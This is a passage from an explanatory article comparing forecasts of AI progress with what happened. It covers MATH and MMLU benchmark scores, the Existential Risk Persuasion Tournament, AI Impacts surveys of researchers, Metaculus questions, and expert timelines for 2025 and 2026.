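| Actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial images | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell far into the upper tail of the forecasts. If the four questions were independent and the 90% intervals were right, two or more results would fall outside their intervals about 5% of the time. But a better language model raises both scores, so the questions are not independent, and the evidence against the forecasters is somewhat weaker than the 5% figure implies.

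On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper note that the forecasters thought a MATH score above 20% by June 2022 was extremely unlikely. They expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, but Google's Minerva reached roughly the 2025 figure in 2022. In December 2021, about ten weeks after the forecasting contest closed, DeepMind's Gopher beat the MMLU score forecast for June 2022.

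Steinhardt had expected even less progress than the forecasters. In 2021, he was surprised that anyone predicted 52% on MATH by 2025, and wrote that his own range might not have included 50%. He suspected that the typical machine-learning researcher would have been even further off, though he had no written predictions from other researchers to confirm this. At least one person had told his group that MATH was a pointless test because the problems were so far beyond what models could do.

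Progress fell short of the forecast on only one test, which used adversarial images. Steinhardt found this worrying because the programs' abilities were improving faster than their resistance to being fooled. But the shortfall was under four points and within the range the forecasters had considered plausible.

### Objections to the contest

The forecasters may not have tried very hard. Each test carried $5,000 in prizes over four years, which is about $80 per participant, or $20 per question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution could be on some questions, so the results may look more surprising than the forecasters found them.

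Steinhardt's best reply was a separate forecast he had bought for about $2,500 from Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record. The group used software without any such limit to predict the best MATH score in 2026. Minerva's 50.3% was at about their 75th percentile, so they had given roughly a one-in-four chance that the best score in 2026 would be higher than the one Google's model reached in 2022.

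He also cited the forecaster Eli Lifland, who had published his predictions. Lifland replied that he had not reached the width limit on the MATH question, but would probably have given high scores more weight if the software had let him combine several distributions. Even then, he thought there was a 90% chance the result would have been above his 95th percentile. For MMLU, he saw a 40% chance that a wider distribution would have put the result inside his 90% interval. The software's limits may therefore explain part of the MMLU miss, but hardly any of the MATH miss.

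The size of the 2022 error is partly luck, because Google published Minerva on 30 June 2022, the day the question closed, apparently by coincidence. If Minerva had appeared a day later, the best published score at closing would have been 6.9%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The longer forecasts do not depend on that day, because Minerva's score would still have been more than double the 21% predicted for 2023. The MMLU result does not depend on it either, because that record was already three months old.

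### The second round, for June 2023

Steinhardt asked other researchers to publish their own predictions and published his on 17 July 2022, after an hour's discussion with his research group. The group first extended the trend in the MATH record, which had risen by about 2.9 points a month, and got 85% by June 2023. Progress on other tests had usually slowed after the first big jump, so they then assumed 60% of the earlier speed and got 71%. They also listed possible improvements to Minerva, such as a better way than majority voting to choose among its answers. Steinhardt then moved his median slightly towards that of Metaculus users.

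For MMLU he noticed that existing models were together already better than the record. Minerva had beaten Chinchilla by 20 points on the science and mathematics subjects, which make up 19 of the 57. A model that matched the better of the two everywhere would score

67.5 + (75.0 − 54.9) × 19 ÷ 57 = 74.2%.

| Forecast for June 2023 (median) | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind | 64.1% | 72.5% |
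| Steinhardt | 73% | 82% |
| Metaculus | 74% | similar to Steinhardt's |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

The MATH result, from an OpenAI team that had fine-tuned GPT-4 on mathematics, fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and GPT-4's MMLU score fell at the 66th. He judged that the Metaculus crowd did slightly better than he did because it expected a little more progress on MMLU.

Steinhardt ranked Hypermind last. Its MATH forecast was good, with a narrow range that contained the result, but the MMLU result was far outside its range for the second year running. Its median MMLU forecast of 72.5% was lower than the 74.2% obtained by combining two published models. Steinhardt had publicly called this median too low, and the Hypermind forecasters had until 14 August to react.

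Two questions are too few to separate skill from luck, so Steinhardt also checked his reasoning. He had named most of the improvements that occurred, but had forgotten that new models would learn from more text as well as be larger. The MATH result also depended on the contest's rules, which excluded scores achieved with a calculator. The OpenAI team gained about ten more points by training a second model to choose among answers, but this gain did not count because of the data the method used. In August 2023 researchers reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could run its own programs.

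### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between the two rounds, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran a larger exercise with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, generalist forecasters with a proven record of accuracy. They made predictions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change, then tried to persuade one another. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, they stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

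By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the actual outcomes. The AI questions included one on QuALITY, a multiple-choice test on long passages of text, and one on the year in which an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

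| Outcome | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did clearly better than the superforecasters on these four questions, though even they gave each outcome less than a 50% chance. The superforecasters' forecasts had been much lower in the first stage, when their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was only 55% because many had not foreseen Minerva or heard of it yet. They later raised their forecasts, but not by enough.

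Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. As individuals, neither beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The median forecast of the whole group was much better than a typical individual's. It seemed to beat the no-change rule slightly, but not the trend rule.

This is weaker support for extending trends in AI than it appears. The institute attributes the rules' success to the many questions about rare events, which did not happen, and about quantities that change slowly. Predicting no change would have failed on all four AI outcomes. Extending a line would not have predicted the MATH result either, because the best published score had not risen between March 2021 and Minerva. After Minerva, the straight line overshot the June 2023 result by 15 points.

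The participants overestimated progress in some technologies outside AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be capturing from the air.

Both groups' worst AI forecast may be for the cost of the most expensive training run in 2030, which Cotra and Piper report they expected to be only about $100 million to $180 million. xAI probably spent close to $500 million on Grok 4 in 2025. The participants assumed that spending would grow by less than 20% a year, although the cost of the largest runs had been more than doubling annually. The experts started with higher figures, but the discussion persuaded them to go lower, which made their forecast less accurate. Cotra and Piper had predicted that a run would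 probably cost more than $1 billion by 2025, which seems to have been too high but was closer.

### What AI researchers expected

The longest series of forecasts by researchers comes from AI Impacts, which surveyed people who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compares the survey from June to August 2022 with those from 2016 and October 2023.

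They asked about two milestones. "High-level machine intelligence" means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labor" means the same for every occupation.

| Survey | Valid answers on machine intelligence | Machine intelligence, 10% chance by | Machine intelligence, 50% chance by | Full automation, 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
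| 2016 | up to 259 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 461 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

The expected date of machine intelligence had hardly moved before 2022. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Horowitz, 2022) reports 2060 from a survey in late 2019, and *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022* (Grace, 2022) gives a preliminary figure of 2059 from the 2022 survey. The expected date then moved 13 years earlier in 14 months. The survey that found this shift covered more conferences, but respondents who had published at the two original conferences held very similar views to the rest.

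The forecast dates mean little, because they depended heavily on how the question was asked. The answers for machines doing every task and machines doing every occupation were about 70 years apart, though the two achievements are almost the same. People who named the year by which the chance would reach 50% put machine intelligence 17 years away on average, compared with 34 years for people who gave probabilities for set years. Only 7.6% of the respondents in 2023 had given the timing a great deal of thought. The change between surveys is more informative, because the team used the same questions both times.

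The shift was smaller for narrower tasks. Of the forecasts for 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average change was one year. Some changed much more. For example, AI Impacts reports that the expected date for automating AI researchers' own jobs moved 25 years earlier. But of the 18 tasks that were also in the 2016 survey, 15 had later forecast dates after ChatGPT than in 2016.

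According to Cotra and Piper, language and programming advanced faster than the 2016 respondents expected, while games and robotics advanced more slowly. The mid-2022 respondents made larger errors on language. They thought it would take years before an AI could write a good high-school history essay or answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert with internet access. Cotra and Piper judge that ChatGPT and GPT-4 achieved both within months. That is fair for the essay but more debatable for the factual questions, because both models still stated falsehoods with confidence.

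### Why the forecasts were too low

Early scores made MATH look harder than it was. Larger models barely seemed to do better, but very few models had been tested, and OpenAI's davinci-002 scored 19.1% when someone tested it. The AI researcher Owain Evans later concluded that a low score after so few attempts calls for a wide distribution of forecasts. On LAMBADA, which tests whether models can predict a passage's final word, the record had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Lifland, too, thought he had paid too little attention to how quickly models had improved on other new language tests.

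New methods also contributed to the forecast errors. When the first contest closed in September 2021, nobody had yet published the chain-of-thought prompting or the majority voting that Minerva relied on. This explains much of the MATH error, but not the MMLU error, because Gopher and Chinchilla answered by picking a letter, without using either method. It doesn't excuse the tournament's participants either, because they could read about both methods before they submitted their last forecasts.

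A forecaster does not have to know the next method to allow for one. In 2022 Steinhardt's group counted six papers since early 2019 that had presented a new best language model, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive at random at that rate, the chance of a year without one is

e^(−1.7) = 18%.

The group therefore put most of its probability on some further advance without having to guess who would make it or how.

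Anchoring, the habit of staying too close to a number one has just seen, would explain Hypermind's results on MMLU. One participant pointed out that Hypermind's page displayed the current record, which might lead poorly informed forecasters to predict lower scores. That participant had known GPT-4's result months before the public and had stayed out of the MMLU question in another contest for that reason. The evidence for anchoring is only suggestive, because forecasters who hadn't updated old forecasts or didn't know about recent papers would have produced much the same data.

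There were hardly any forecasts of the event that surprised the public most, the rapid adoption of ChatGPT. Steinhardt's contest was mostly about test scores, and Grace's team told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption". The 2022 forecast about models like GPT-3 covered how many organisations would build them, and bets inside OpenAI on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week were far too low. Schools and employers could not have learned from any of these that 100 million people might soon be using a chatbot. Better forecasts of test scores would not have helped them much either, because the technology for such a chatbot had existed for most of 2022.

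### Evidence against a general bias

Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risks, commissioned 111 questions on Metaculus, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) calculated the percentile of the forecast at which each result fell. Overall, the percentiles were spread evenly, as one would expect from an unbiased forecaster. The impression that everybody underestimated AI comes largely from two famous tests, which covered less ground than these questions.

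The average combined errors in opposite directions: the crowd had underestimated scores on AI tests but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. It may also have slightly overestimated economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. Prieto doubts that all of these measure AI progress. Some questions covered the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and others depended on graphics-card prices, which had soared because of supply problems and demand from cryptocurrency miners. The underestimate on tests is more relevant to language models, and he was about 80% confident that it was real. An earlier analysis of 64 questions, summarised by Open Philanthropy (2023), had found weak signs of the opposite bias.

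The forecasts were also rather vague. Their average log score was 0.70, which corresponds to putting about 1.6 times as much probability on the result as a uniform distribution does. The average for all comparable questions on Metaculus was 2.17, or 4.5 times as much. Peter Mühlbacher, who works for Metaculus, objected that many AI questions had closed more than a year before the answer was known, which is unusual on the site.

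About 70% of the AI forecasts beat the uniform distribution. Mühlbacher pointed out that even perfect knowledge of the odds does not guarantee a much higher figure. For example, someone who knows the exact odds for the sum of two dice beats a uniform forecast only when the sum is between 5 and 9, which happens two thirds of the time.

Forecasts for 2025 provide more recent evidence. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, collected predictions from 421 people around the beginning of that year, and Epoch AI compared them with the results:

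| Question for the end of 2025 | Value when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
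| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five test forecasts were almost exact, and the one for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Only the Cybench forecast was off by as much as 20 points. Some respondents had expected companies not to publish high cybersecurity scores, because doing so would attract scrutiny.

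These forecasters had an easier task than those of 2021, because they were predicting about a year ahead and OpenAI's o3 had already raised the FrontierMath record to 24% before some of them answered. They were also an unusual group, recruited mostly through the AI Digest's newsletter and social media, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their success shows that test scores can be predicted a year ahead, but it doesn't show that researchers in general had become better at predicting them.

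The respondents' errors were larger on questions that weren't about the tests. They underestimated revenue, partly because the survey's starting figure was out of date. The correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Some of the more optimistic respondents assumed that revenue would triple, which would have brought it to only $19.2 billion, but it grew 4.8-fold. They overestimated public concern, so their forecasts of AI's effects on society showed no consistent bias either.

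### Experts' timelines in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them to forecast the time horizon of the best AI model, a measure of progress used by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of the software tasks, in hours of work for a human expert, that a model completes 80% of the time. The best model's time horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster predicted 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

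The panel's experts and superforecasters both expected AI to have a larger effect on society by 2040 than they had in summer 2025, and the superforecasters had raised their forecasts more. The superforecasters, who had been the more sceptical group in 2022, now expected models to complete eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals on nearly all the tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median forecast for the date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

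These dates are not directly comparable with the 2047 date from the 2023 survey, which also covered physical work and had different respondents. They also leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Including it lowers the experts' probability of AGI by 2050 from 50% to roughly 40%, and the probability does not pass 50% until the late 2050s.
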